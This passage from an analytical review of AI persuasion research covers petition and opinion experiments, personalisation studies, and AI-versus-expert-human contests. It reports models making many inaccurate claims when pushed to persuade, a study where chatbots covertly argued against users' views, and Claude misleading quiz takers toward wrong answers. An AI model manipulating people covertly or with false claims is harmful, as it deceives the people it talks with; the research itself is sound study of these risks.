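| GPT-4.5 | 15.5 / 10.5 | 22.3 / 8.3 | 72% / 82% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 15.4 / 11.8 | 27.8 / 9.4 | 62% / 78% |

The information strategy made every model more persuasive and less accurate. It raised the newer GPT-4o's accurate claims per conversation from about 7 to 17, and its inaccurate claims from about 2 to 11. The researchers used a statistical model to identify the conversations likely to be most persuasive, and 30% of the claims in these were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

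False claims might be a side effect of making many claims quickly, because a model that has used its best evidence turns to facts on which it is less reliable. Three results favour this explanation over the alternative, that false claims persuade better because a model can invent exactly the fact an argument needs. Grok-3 made the most claims and the least accurate ones, yet it was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

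If errors are a side effect, persuasion and accuracy don't have to conflict. An AI that knew more could make 25 claims and get nearly all of them right. The experiments also don't test what happens when someone who was persuaded later discovers that a third of the claims were false. That could hurt the persuader more than the extra claims helped.

### A combined strategy for getting signatures

The petition experiments, two studies with 14,779 people in total, tested mixing styles for a different goal. In the second study, in March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had four models ask people to sign real petitions on topics such as facial recognition, pig farming and voting reform. The models used eight strategies, each with about 1,000 people, and the control group had about 2,000.

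The researchers chose strategies that might move people to act. Besides using emotion, planning and regret, a model could lead someone from shared values to an explicit pledge, or describe them as the kind of person who acts on their beliefs. It could also give evidence that individual actions make a difference, or use the information strategy from the opinion studies, which gives facts about the issue. The combined strategy again let the model mix all the others.

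The combined strategy raised signing by 23.7 percentage points over the control group. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them to a pledge raised it by 20.6. Giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points. Chance would not easily explain the differences among the eight strategies or the combined strategy's lead over facts.

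Mixing's lead of 2.5 points over planning, a gain of about an eighth, is less certain. With 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on such a difference is about 4 points either way, so planning could be just as good. But planning was the best of seven single strategies, and the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck, so the advantage of mixing over the best single strategy could be somewhat larger than 2.5 points.

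After the conversation, people rated how strongly they had felt the reaction each strategy aims for, such as anticipating regret or having a clear plan. Single strategies mostly produced their intended reactions, while the combined strategy scored high on nearly all the reactions. This is some evidence that the styles did not cancel each other out, though a halo effect could also have contributed to the high scores.

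Mixing may have done better here than in the opinion studies because no single strategy stood out. A model loses little by switching among seven strategies that work about equally well, but if facts are clearly the best way to change someone's mind, every turn it uses for something else makes it less persuasive. Signing may also involve several steps. Someone has to care about the cause, think a signature will matter, and then fill in the form, and different styles might help with different steps.

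### Changing minds and getting people to act

The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions than for signing the petition. The strategies' effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so the most effective strategy changed opinions about twelve times as much as the least effective. For signing, the best strategy was only about one and a half times as effective as the worst.

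Information was the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. The first petition study, with 8,000 people, had a similar result. Facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the two had almost the same effect on signing, about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

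Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' attitudes changed less only because they had little room to move up the scale, and concluded that this was not the only reason. People who already oppose facial recognition may need only a reason to act now, rather than more evidence against it.

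The best style therefore depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign could use facts to win over opponents and then help its new supporters make a plan to act. Someone who excelled only at using facts would do well at the first task and less well at the second. Combining styles can therefore be valuable across a campaign, even if mixing them in one conversation adds little.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and the people in these studies were paid to have the conversation. The conversations had smaller effects on donations. In the second study, they made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation behind the petition. Nobody knows whether a combined strategy would help persuade people to do more demanding things, such as getting vaccinated or changing their diet.

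### What 15 and 8 conditions can show

The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was near zero in both studies, but the first study's 0.05 is based on only 15 versions of the AI and the second's 0.18 on only eight strategies. The margin of error around the 0.18 runs from −0.60 to 0.79. A correlation would have to exceed 0.51 with 15 conditions, or 0.71 with eight, to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard.

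With only eight conditions, a single strategy can also strongly affect the correlation. Information was at the top for attitudes and at the bottom for signing, and without it the correlation would be higher than 0.18.

Chance variation also makes the relationship look weaker. In the first study, each version of the AI talked with only about 430 people, so chance could easily shift its measured effect on signing by 2 percentage points. If the versions' true effects also differed by about that much, half of the variation in the results would come from chance. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.35, even if the researchers had measured attitudes perfectly.

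The results for the information strategy are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things, because they come from comparisons between large groups of people. The data on learning also support this. In both studies, people's sense of having learned something correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.85 in the second study) but slightly negatively with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The negative correlations are very uncertain, but they are clearly lower than the correlations with attitudes.

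### Correlation across strategies and across persuaders

All of these correlations are across strategies or versions of an AI, but the headroom formula requires a correlation across human persuaders, which could be completely different. Suppose Ann changes opinions by 10 pp and signing by 16 pp when she gives facts, and by 5 pp and 21 pp when she helps people make a plan. Ben uses the same two strategies with exactly half the effect. The correlation across strategies is negative, because the strategy that changes opinions more increases signing less. The correlation across people is positive, because Ann has a larger effect than Ben on both outcomes. So a correlation of 0.05 across versions of an AI is no reason to use 0.05 in the formula.

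The first petition study comes slightly closer to comparing persuaders, because its 15 versions came from five models. But each model produced three versions under different instructions, so the correlation mixes differences between models with differences between instructions. Averaging each model's results would leave only five points, and a correlation across five points has to exceed 0.88 to be distinguishable from zero.

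Among the four models in the third opinion study, those that were more persuasive with the information strategy were generally also more persuasive with the other instructions. The two sets of effects in the table correlate at about 0.92. This looks like a general factor, but four models are too few to establish one, especially since two of them are versions of GPT-4o. The other instructions also include debate and the combined strategy, which rely on facts as the information strategy does.

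Even a firm result would describe AI models, not people. Training that improves a model's use of language could improve both its arguments and its stories, whereas a person may have to practise each separately. If so, persuasive skills could be closely related in AI models but only loosely related in humans, and an AI would then gain the most from being good at all of them.

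## A different style for each person

An AI can avoid mixing styles by using a different one for each person. How much more persuasive this makes it depends on how much people differ in which style persuades them most, and on how often the AI picks the right one.

### Two styles and two kinds of listener

Suppose facts move half of all listeners by 10 percentage points and a story moves them by 6, while the other half are moved 6 points by facts and 10 by a story. A persuader who can't tell the two groups apart averages 8 points with either style, so mastering the second one gains them nothing. Someone who always picks the better style for each listener averages 10. Someone who picks it 60% of the time averages 8.4 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6), only a fifth of the possible gain.

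The table gives the average effect in percentage points for this case and two others.

| | Listeners split evenly | 70% prefer facts | Everyone prefers facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single style for everyone | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Style chosen for each person, always right | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Style chosen for each person, right 60% of the time | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.3 |

If 70% of listeners prefer facts, matching the style to each listener beats giving everyone facts only if the persuader guesses preferences correctly more than 70% of the time. A persuader who is right 60% of the time should give everyone facts. In the last column, half of the listeners move 10 percentage points with facts and 6 with stories, and the other half move 7 with facts and 5 with stories. The two halves differ in how far they move, but facts work better on both, so even perfect matching adds nothing.

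*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that personalising gives a persuader strictly more options than sending everyone the same message, so the useful questions are which method works best and how much it adds. That argument holds for a persuader who knows when to ignore what it has learned about someone, but one who always acts on a weak hunch can do worse than one who knows nothing about the person.

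### People who are easy to persuade

In the 1950s, the psychologists Irving Janis and Peter Field gave 185 students persuasive messages on several topics, using different kinds of appeal. Students who changed their opinions more after one message tended to change them more after others. Janis and Field inferred a general factor of persuadability, meaning that some people are easier to persuade than others whatever the topic or appeal.

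Matching styles to people can still help when a general factor makes some people more persuadable in every style. Suppose facts move Maria by 12 pp and a story moves her by 8, while facts move Tom by 3 and a story moves him by 5. Maria is more persuadable than Tom in both styles, as a general factor predicts. Giving both of them facts would move them by 7.5 pp on average, and giving both a story would move them by 6.5, but giving Maria facts and Tom a story would move them by 8.5. The gain from matching depends on how people's responses to each style differ after accounting for their overall persuadability.

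Those remaining differences may be small. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reviews earlier work and notes that political messages tend to sway people of different demographics in broadly similar ways.

Research on message design is less clear. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the other side's case. The better option's average advantage was typically a correlation of only about 0.10. It also couldn't be relied on to win in a new study, even one that met several conditions that were supposed to favour it. The results may vary because listeners differ in ways nobody can yet predict, or because one researcher's story was better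 than another's.

### What the matched message competes with

In the evenly split example, the right style beats the wrong one by 4 percentage points, but matching the style to each person beats using one style for everyone by only 2. Experiments that compare matched messages with mismatched ones can therefore overstate how much matching would help a persuader who already has a good general message.

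In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had an AI model write one iPhone advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts, along with similar pairs for other traits. People rated which advertisement in each pair was more effective. In a sample of 471, people one standard deviation more extraverted favoured the extravert version by 0.29 standard deviations more. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.16 and 0.20, and agreeableness made no difference. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personality had no detectable effect. But the rating scale didn't let people compare the tailored advertisements with an ordinary one, which both extraverts and introverts might have preferred.

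The measured benefit of matching advertisements to personality can be several times larger or smaller depending on the comparison. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes experiments on political advertisements matched this way. It counts people as persuaded if they would rate an advertisement above the midpoint for persuasiveness. In a simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people in every 100,000, while replacing the worst match with the best persuaded 11,405 more.

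Hackenburg and Margetts compared targeted messages with messages written for everyone. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words per message on four policy issues, using up to nine facts about the reader for the targeted versions. The untargeted messages moved opinions by 6.20 percentage points, compared with 4.83 for messages fitted to the reader's real attributes and 3.12 for messages fitted to the wrong attributes. Only the difference between the untargeted and wrongly targeted messages was statistically significant. On support for NATO, the untargeted message moved opinions by 8.37 points, the correctly targeted one by 5.62 and the wrongly targeted one by 0.96. Without the untargeted message, the NATO result would have looked like strong evidence that matching messages to readers works.

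Extra facts about the reader didn't help much either. Each added an estimated 0.13 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype of each group, which real members found unconvincing or off-putting.

The largest body of evidence for matching is *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on messages that fit people's motives. For example, people who want to make contacts respond better to a volunteering appeal about networking, while more altruistic people respond better to one about helping society. Matching messages to motives had an average correlation of 0.20 with persuasion. Most reviews of other kinds of matching, such as by age or beliefs about risk, found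 correlations below 0.10.

A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between groups. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, this difference would be 10 points, more than an AI conversation usually achieves. It is hard to believe that matching adds this much to a good general message. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found larger effects when the matched message competed with one that conflicted with people's motives. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) points out that studies commonly confuse the benefit of matching with the harm of mismatching, and reports two experiments on how mismatched messages can reduce persuasion. Much of the value of knowing a listener may therefore come from avoiding styles that would put them off.

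### What the persuader knows, and what it can change

An AI can know someone's age and politics without knowing which style will persuade them. In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. In the first, the AI's instructions included the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the third, a separate model used the same information to choose the most persuasive of 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn.

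Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points (with a margin of error of about 0.2) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Telling the AI to use facts added about five times as much as personalisation did on average.

In the evenly split example, a persuader who picks the listener's better style 60% of the time gains about 0.43 pp. But perfect matching would give the same gain if listeners' better and worse styles differed by less than 1 pp. So the average gain alone doesn't show whether people respond alike or the models failed to work out how they differ.

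These experiments also tested something narrower than switching styles. A model instructed to tell stories could look for a more suitable story, but it couldn't switch to facts for a listener who wanted them. Models with the plain or combined instruction had more freedom, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that the reply-choosing model selected only among replies written under the same instruction, and that choosing across instructions would probably work better. The models without personal information also had some information about the listener, because they could read whatever the person typed during the conversation.

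A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. For GPT-4 without the information, the odds were 22% higher, which could easily be chance. Human debaters did no better with the information than without it.

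The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. Their best estimate is still a 49% increase in the odds, but the margin of error runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. That range is consistent with both a large benefit and the small one in the Levers experiments.

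The debates offer little evidence that GPT-4 changed its style. Its arguments were much the same with and without the personal information on measures such as analytical language and emotional tone. If the information helped, it was probably by changing which arguments GPT-4 used.

A persuader can also use experiments to learn which message suits whom. Ben Tappin and colleagues did this in a 2023 study of political microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to different people. They tested advertisements in advance and used the results to predict which one would work best on each person. MIT Sloan reported that targeting by a single attribute was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the advertisement expected to work best on average. Adding more attributes, such as age and moral values on top of ideology, did not help further. David Rand, a member of the team,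 told MIT News that this was not much evidence for microtargeting as people usually imagine it.

The advantage also depended on the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that in Tappin's data even randomly chosen messages moved opinions on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Only targeted messages clearly moved opinions on an immigration policy. So people do sometimes differ in what persuades them, and testing can reveal how. But Tappin's team needed only one attribute to capture all the differences it could use, not a separate style for each person.

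The review by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues suggests that matching a message to a listener is difficult partly because it requires knowing the listener's motives. Matching worked better when researchers had created a motive in people than when they had measured an existing one. An experimenter who has just put someone in a particular frame of mind can be fairly sure which message fits. Matching also worked better when it was based on a person's situation than when it was based on lasting traits. An AI might therefore gain more by noticing that someone is in a hurry today than by working out that they are an introvert.

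### Preferring a message and being moved by it

Studies of personality matching often ask people which message they find more persuasive, while the Levers experiments and the GPT-4 debates measured changes in opinion. A message that people rate as persuasive may not change their opinions or behavior, just as ratings of charismatic speakers were poor predictors of donations. Someone may enjoy an advertisement written for extraverts without becoming more likely to buy the phone. Across seven sub-studies with a total of 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues found significant benefits from matching in 20 of 33 tests. But the benefits were not significant in a sub-study that asked how much people would pay.

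*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* reports another large set of preferences between messages written for opposite personalities. Personality predicted which message people preferred in 16 of 18 tests, with differences of 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations between people high and low in a trait. However, in 13 of the 18 tests the participants as a group also preferred one of the two messages, which the researchers attribute to the topic. For instance, a lively message might suit a music festival even when the reader is shy. If this shared preference is strong enough, introverts and extraverts will both choose the lively message, though by different margins, and giving introverts a different one will gain nothing.

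### Learning about one person over time

Most of these experiments gave the persuader a short profile and one chance to use it. An assistant that talks with someone for years could know far more. Jake Teeny, one of Matz's co-authors, tells Kellogg Insight that chatbots could adjust their tone and arguments in response to a person's remarks, which humans would find difficult to do during a conversation. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their results don't rule out a benefit from personalisation, and they expect that one may emerge with future models or different methods.

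Researchers have begun to build systems that learn from longer histories. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a method that picks out the parts of a person's past activity that help predict what will persuade them. The useful details depend on the context, so a fixed list of traits works poorly. *MERIT* (2026) is a system for selling insurance to the same customer persona year after year. It stores a summary of each conversation, an estimate of how persuadable the persona is, and a record of which price concessions worked. Before each reply, it retrieves the eight most relevant past lessons.

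A long history with a listener may be of limited use, because the result of any one conversation depends heavily on chance. In the evenly split example, suppose that chance gives each result a standard deviation of 15 pp, the figure used earlier for canvassers. A persuader who tries each style once on a listener and keeps whichever worked better picks the right style about 57% of the time. Two conversations in each style raise this to about 60%, and 28 in each raise it to 84%. Few people would sit through 56 persuasive conversations and rate their opinion after each one. An AI would probably do better to pool results from millions of people and learn which signs, such as the questions someone asks, go with a preference for facts.

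Knowing more about someone can also put them off. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey about the person, and a third had no personal information. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make the AI seem more competent or useful. After the first day's conversation, they were less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions than from the one with no personal information, by 0.35 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.41 for the one with the survey. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Willingness to take advice rose over the five days in every group, and fastest in the survey group, which had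 nearly caught up by the end.

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion by a familiar assistant over a longer period. Their 3,160 participants used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, and those who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot moved them by 0.36. The experiment doesn't show whether personalisation mattered, because it didn't compare chatbots that knew more about their users with ones that knew less. The covert chatbots also had few chances to persuade anyone. Basic income never came up for 40% of the people assigned to one, even after the researchers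 added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage suitable conversations.

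## AI against tournament winners, canvassers and champion debaters

The experiments on mixing styles and matching them to people mostly compared one AI with another. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared AI with skilled human persuaders, paid them well and gave most of them time to prepare. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The first three measured opinions on ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age and keeping the monarchy, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking with a person or an AI.

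### The human persuaders

The least prepared group was 132 online workers recruited at random. They earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.

The researchers held a tournament to find better persuaders in the same population. Over three weeks, 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations in four rounds, and the most persuasive in each round advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. By then each had held about 13 conversations.

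The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research, and practised persuading about five real people. They also chose which policies to argue for by voting for the ones on which they expected to be most persuasive.

The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the list of policies a week in advance.

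Every group except the random workers competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. A debater who matched the AI would have earned £15 per conversation, and the average was about £8.50.

The human persuaders competed against six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's two Claude Opus models were the strongest persuaders, as Clark notes in *Import AI 462*, his newsletter on AI research. In the three opinion experiments, the researchers told every model to use the information strategy, which had worked best in their earlier tests.

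### What happened to opinions

The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Number of people | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
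| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | – | about 9.7 | 4.2 |
| AI | – | about 13.9 | – |

The 13.9 combines the first two experiments, so subtracting the other effects from it doesn't reproduce every lead exactly.

AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Its lead was largest among people who had opposed the policy before the conversation. After talking with AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The lead was smaller among people who already leaned towards the policy, perhaps partly because they had less room to move.

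The canvassers, who had held thousands of conversations, did no better than tournament winners who had held 13. We would expect this if persuasive sub-skills are only loosely related, because raising money for a living may be poor training for discussing pensions by text. But the canvassers also had less help, with no paid preparation, no practice on the platform and no bonus for each conversation. A cleaner test would have had the canvassers and debaters do each other's work, but the debaters never had to raise money.

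Coaching helped the debaters a little at most. Forty-three of them came back for the second experiment and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made about 4.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation, up from about 3. In a direct comparison, the estimated improvement in their persuasive effect was 1.0 pp, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5.

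### Length and speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI that had to write like a debater, with replies of about 51 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day to bring the overall average back on target. If a share p of the conversations is complete with an average of M words, and the target is E, the next limit is:

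(E − pM) / (1 − p)

If the target were 50 words and the first 40% of conversations had averaged 60, the next limit would be about 43.

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 pp and a margin of error of about 1.7. The restriction reduced how informative people found the AI more than how warm they found it. People who talked to the restricted AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower than people who talked to the unrestricted AI. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment were only 6 or 7 points lower, and they found the restricted AI more human.

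*gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an online commentary, describes this as a mixed picture that depends on what counts as a fair comparison. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for anyone worried about AI's influence, since no real campaign would make an AI wait 92 seconds. The restricted result, which shows no advantage for AI, is more informative about whether AI chooses its words better than a champion debater.

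The chat interface also slowed the humans down. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A human campaigner with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap.

### Facts, and what the facts leave out

The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, and for the same share among the human groups alone. The researchers used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 should help about as much as going from 15 to 30. After adjusting for the number of claims, they no longer found a clear difference in persuasive effect between AI and people.

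This is good evidence that volume produced much of the AI's lead, but the number of claims can't be the only factor. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 4.6, yet they were equally persuasive. The unrestricted AI made three times as many claims as the restricted AI and was 4.2 pp more persuasive. At that rate, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 pp. When the researchers included the restricted AI in their own analysis, people also did 1.4 pp better than their number of claims would predict, though the margin of error just includes zero.

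The debaters may therefore have been more persuasive per claim than the AI. They may have picked the one fact that answered the other person's objection, or relied on arguments that contain nothing to fact-check. The restriction also changed the length of the replies, the delay and the number of facts at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Long replies might persuade partly by making the writer seem expert.

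The AI was instructed to use a single strategy, and it beat debaters, canvassers and tournament winners by saying more, so these results don't look like an AI combining the styles of many persuaders. It could write 294 good words in a second, which no one on Alexander's list can do. The humans hadn't neglected a style that would have served them better, since stories, appeals to values and listening worked no better for them than facts.

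If the debaters do get more out of each claim, an AI that learned to do the same and kept its speed might gain a few more points. That would be a case of combining skills, but the two advantages together might add less than the sum of their separate effects, because choosing the best four facts matters less when the AI can use 37.

### Raising money

For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose fundraising for Save the Children, a task that gave the canvassers the advantage of experience. Their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the earlier experiments. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, the person being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

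People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.4p more than the control group, while people who talked with the AI gave 17.2p more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 10.8p, with a margin of error from 6.4p to 15.1p. The AI's effect was about 2.7 times the canvassers', but this ratio is less certain than the difference because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

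Hackenburg and colleagues had again told the AI to use only one strategy, this time giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But the people being persuaded rated it above the canvassers on all seven approaches in the questionnaire, including six it had not been told to use. Its largest lead was 15 points, on helping people plan to give. It led by 12.6 points on moving people towards a commitment, and by only 10.3 on the assigned strategy.

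Claude may therefore have mixed styles without being told to, and this is the best sign in the four experiments that an AI beat experts by combining them. But the ratings could also reflect a halo effect, since persuadees scored the AI higher on all 14 questions about these approaches and also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk with. The researchers didn't test a slower, briefer AI on donations, so nobody knows whether volume explains this result too. Volume may matter less here, since facts about the issue were the weakest way to get signatures in the petition experiments.

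In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees to a follow-up survey. This was typically ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments, about five months after those in the third, and about four and a half after those in the fourth. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. People from the donation experiment received another £1 to keep or give away, and the earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

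### How good the best human might be

These results compare AI with the average member of each group, but Alexander's claim concerns the best individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for individuals who rivalled AI by estimating an effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. They made 318 estimates, counting the coached debaters twice, before and after coaching. The highest, 9.9 pp for a coached debater, was 4.0 pp below the AI's average.

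The estimate of 9.9 for the best coached debater is weaker evidence of a limit than it sounds. To allow for luck, the method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which was 9.7 for the coached debaters. This makes 9.9 a cautious estimate, and the debater could be considerably better than that.

The researchers also estimated each person's effect without this adjustment. Three of the 318 people then beat AI by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers point out that chance alone would produce about 16. But that figure assumes every human is exactly as good as AI. Finding only three shows that humans as a group are less persuasive than AI, which the averages had already shown. It doesn't rule out a few people who match AI. If chance gives each conversation a standard deviation of 15 pp, as assumed earlier, the result for someone with 13 conversations is typically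 off by about 4 pp.

Estimates of the very best human therefore depend on the spread between persuaders, and the published results imply two different values for it. The pooled estimate is 0.7 pp. But the researchers also report that a new persuader drawn from the same population as the tournament winners would have a 0.09% chance of beating AI. On a bell curve, that puts AI about 3.1 standard deviations above the average persuader in that population. AI was 6.7 pp above the tournament winners, so one standard deviation would be about 2.1 pp, or about 1.8 pp using AI's 5.6 pp lead from the first experiment.

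The conclusion reverses depending on which of these spreads is used. The table applies each spread, and one in between, to a debater 6 standard deviations above average, which is where Alexander puts Clinton.

| Spread (pp) | Debater at +6 (pp) | Coached debater at +6 (pp) | Tournament winners who would beat AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 13.9 | effectively none |
| 1.4 | 16.7 | 18.1 | about one in a million |
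| about 2.1 | 20.9 | 22.3 | about one in 1,100 |

If the spread is 0.7 pp, even a debater as exceptional as Clinton would lose to today's AI without coaching and tie with it after coaching. If the spread is 2.1 pp, the debater would win easily either way. An uncoached debater at +6 would match AI at a spread of only 0.93 pp.

Such values are hard to tell apart with data from these experiments. On the same assumption about chance, the average results of 318 equally skilled persuaders with about 13 conversations each would have a standard deviation of 4.1 pp. A true spread of 0.7 pp in skill would raise that to 4.2, and a true spread of 2.1 would raise it to 4.6. The margin of error on the standard deviation is about 0.3, so any true spread from zero to nearly 2 pp would fit a pooled estimate of 0.7. For the 87 tournament winners alone, the margin is about twice as large. Both published results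 could also be right if tournament winners differ from one another more than debaters do.

The tournament gives a separate check on how much people differ in persuasiveness. Its winners were 2.5 pp more persuasive than the random workers. If the standard deviation between people is only 0.7 pp, picking the top tenth perfectly would give a group 1.2 pp better than average. With only 13 conversations per person, many picks would be wrong, and selection would add about 0.2 pp. With a standard deviation of 2.1 pp, it would add about 1.7 pp. Either the standard deviation is above 0.7 pp, or most of the winners' advantage came from practice, higher pay and the chance of a £1,000 prize.

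The coached debaters' results also cast doubt on whether the 0.7 pp spread applies to people in general. If it did, then starting from the random workers' 4.7 pp, the best of eight billion people would reach 9.1 pp. The 43 coached debaters averaged 9.7 pp. They can't all be better than the best person alive, so either preparation must make people much more persuasive or the spread across the whole population must be wider.

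The earlier estimates of how much an AI could gain by combining sub-skills have the same weakness, because they used a spread of 0.7 pp. With a spread of 2.1 pp, the 2.2 pp lead at a correlation of 0.3 would become 6.6 pp.

A large lead also doesn't prove that the AI combined several skills. If the standard deviation among workers is 0.7 percentage points, the AI was about 13 standard deviations more persuasive than the average random worker. A system that matched the best human on each of five unrelated sub-skills would have a similar lead, 14.1 standard deviations, but this AI used one strategy and very long replies.

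### Quizzes with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on quiz questions, which have right answers, unlike opinions on policy. People earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding but were ordinary online workers, not experts.

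When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. The gap was 3.5 points when the persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when they argued for the wrong one. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. This fell to 62.4% when a human tried to mislead them and to 55.1% when Claude did.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly outperform human persuaders overall, but it was better than they were at misleading people. This comparison is weaker evidence because the human persuaders came from the first experiment.

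Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank, from about 13 points on the first question by about a point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed confident in the right answer while Claude pushed the wrong one, they followed it less afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A single conversation may therefore overstate how persuasive an AI would be to someone who repeatedly notices that it is wrong.

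Liu and colleagues examined whether wording explained Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so length is an obvious candidate here too. Claude also used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often. In a statistical model with five features of the text, these words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's advantage. Length accounted for about 4.8 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero.

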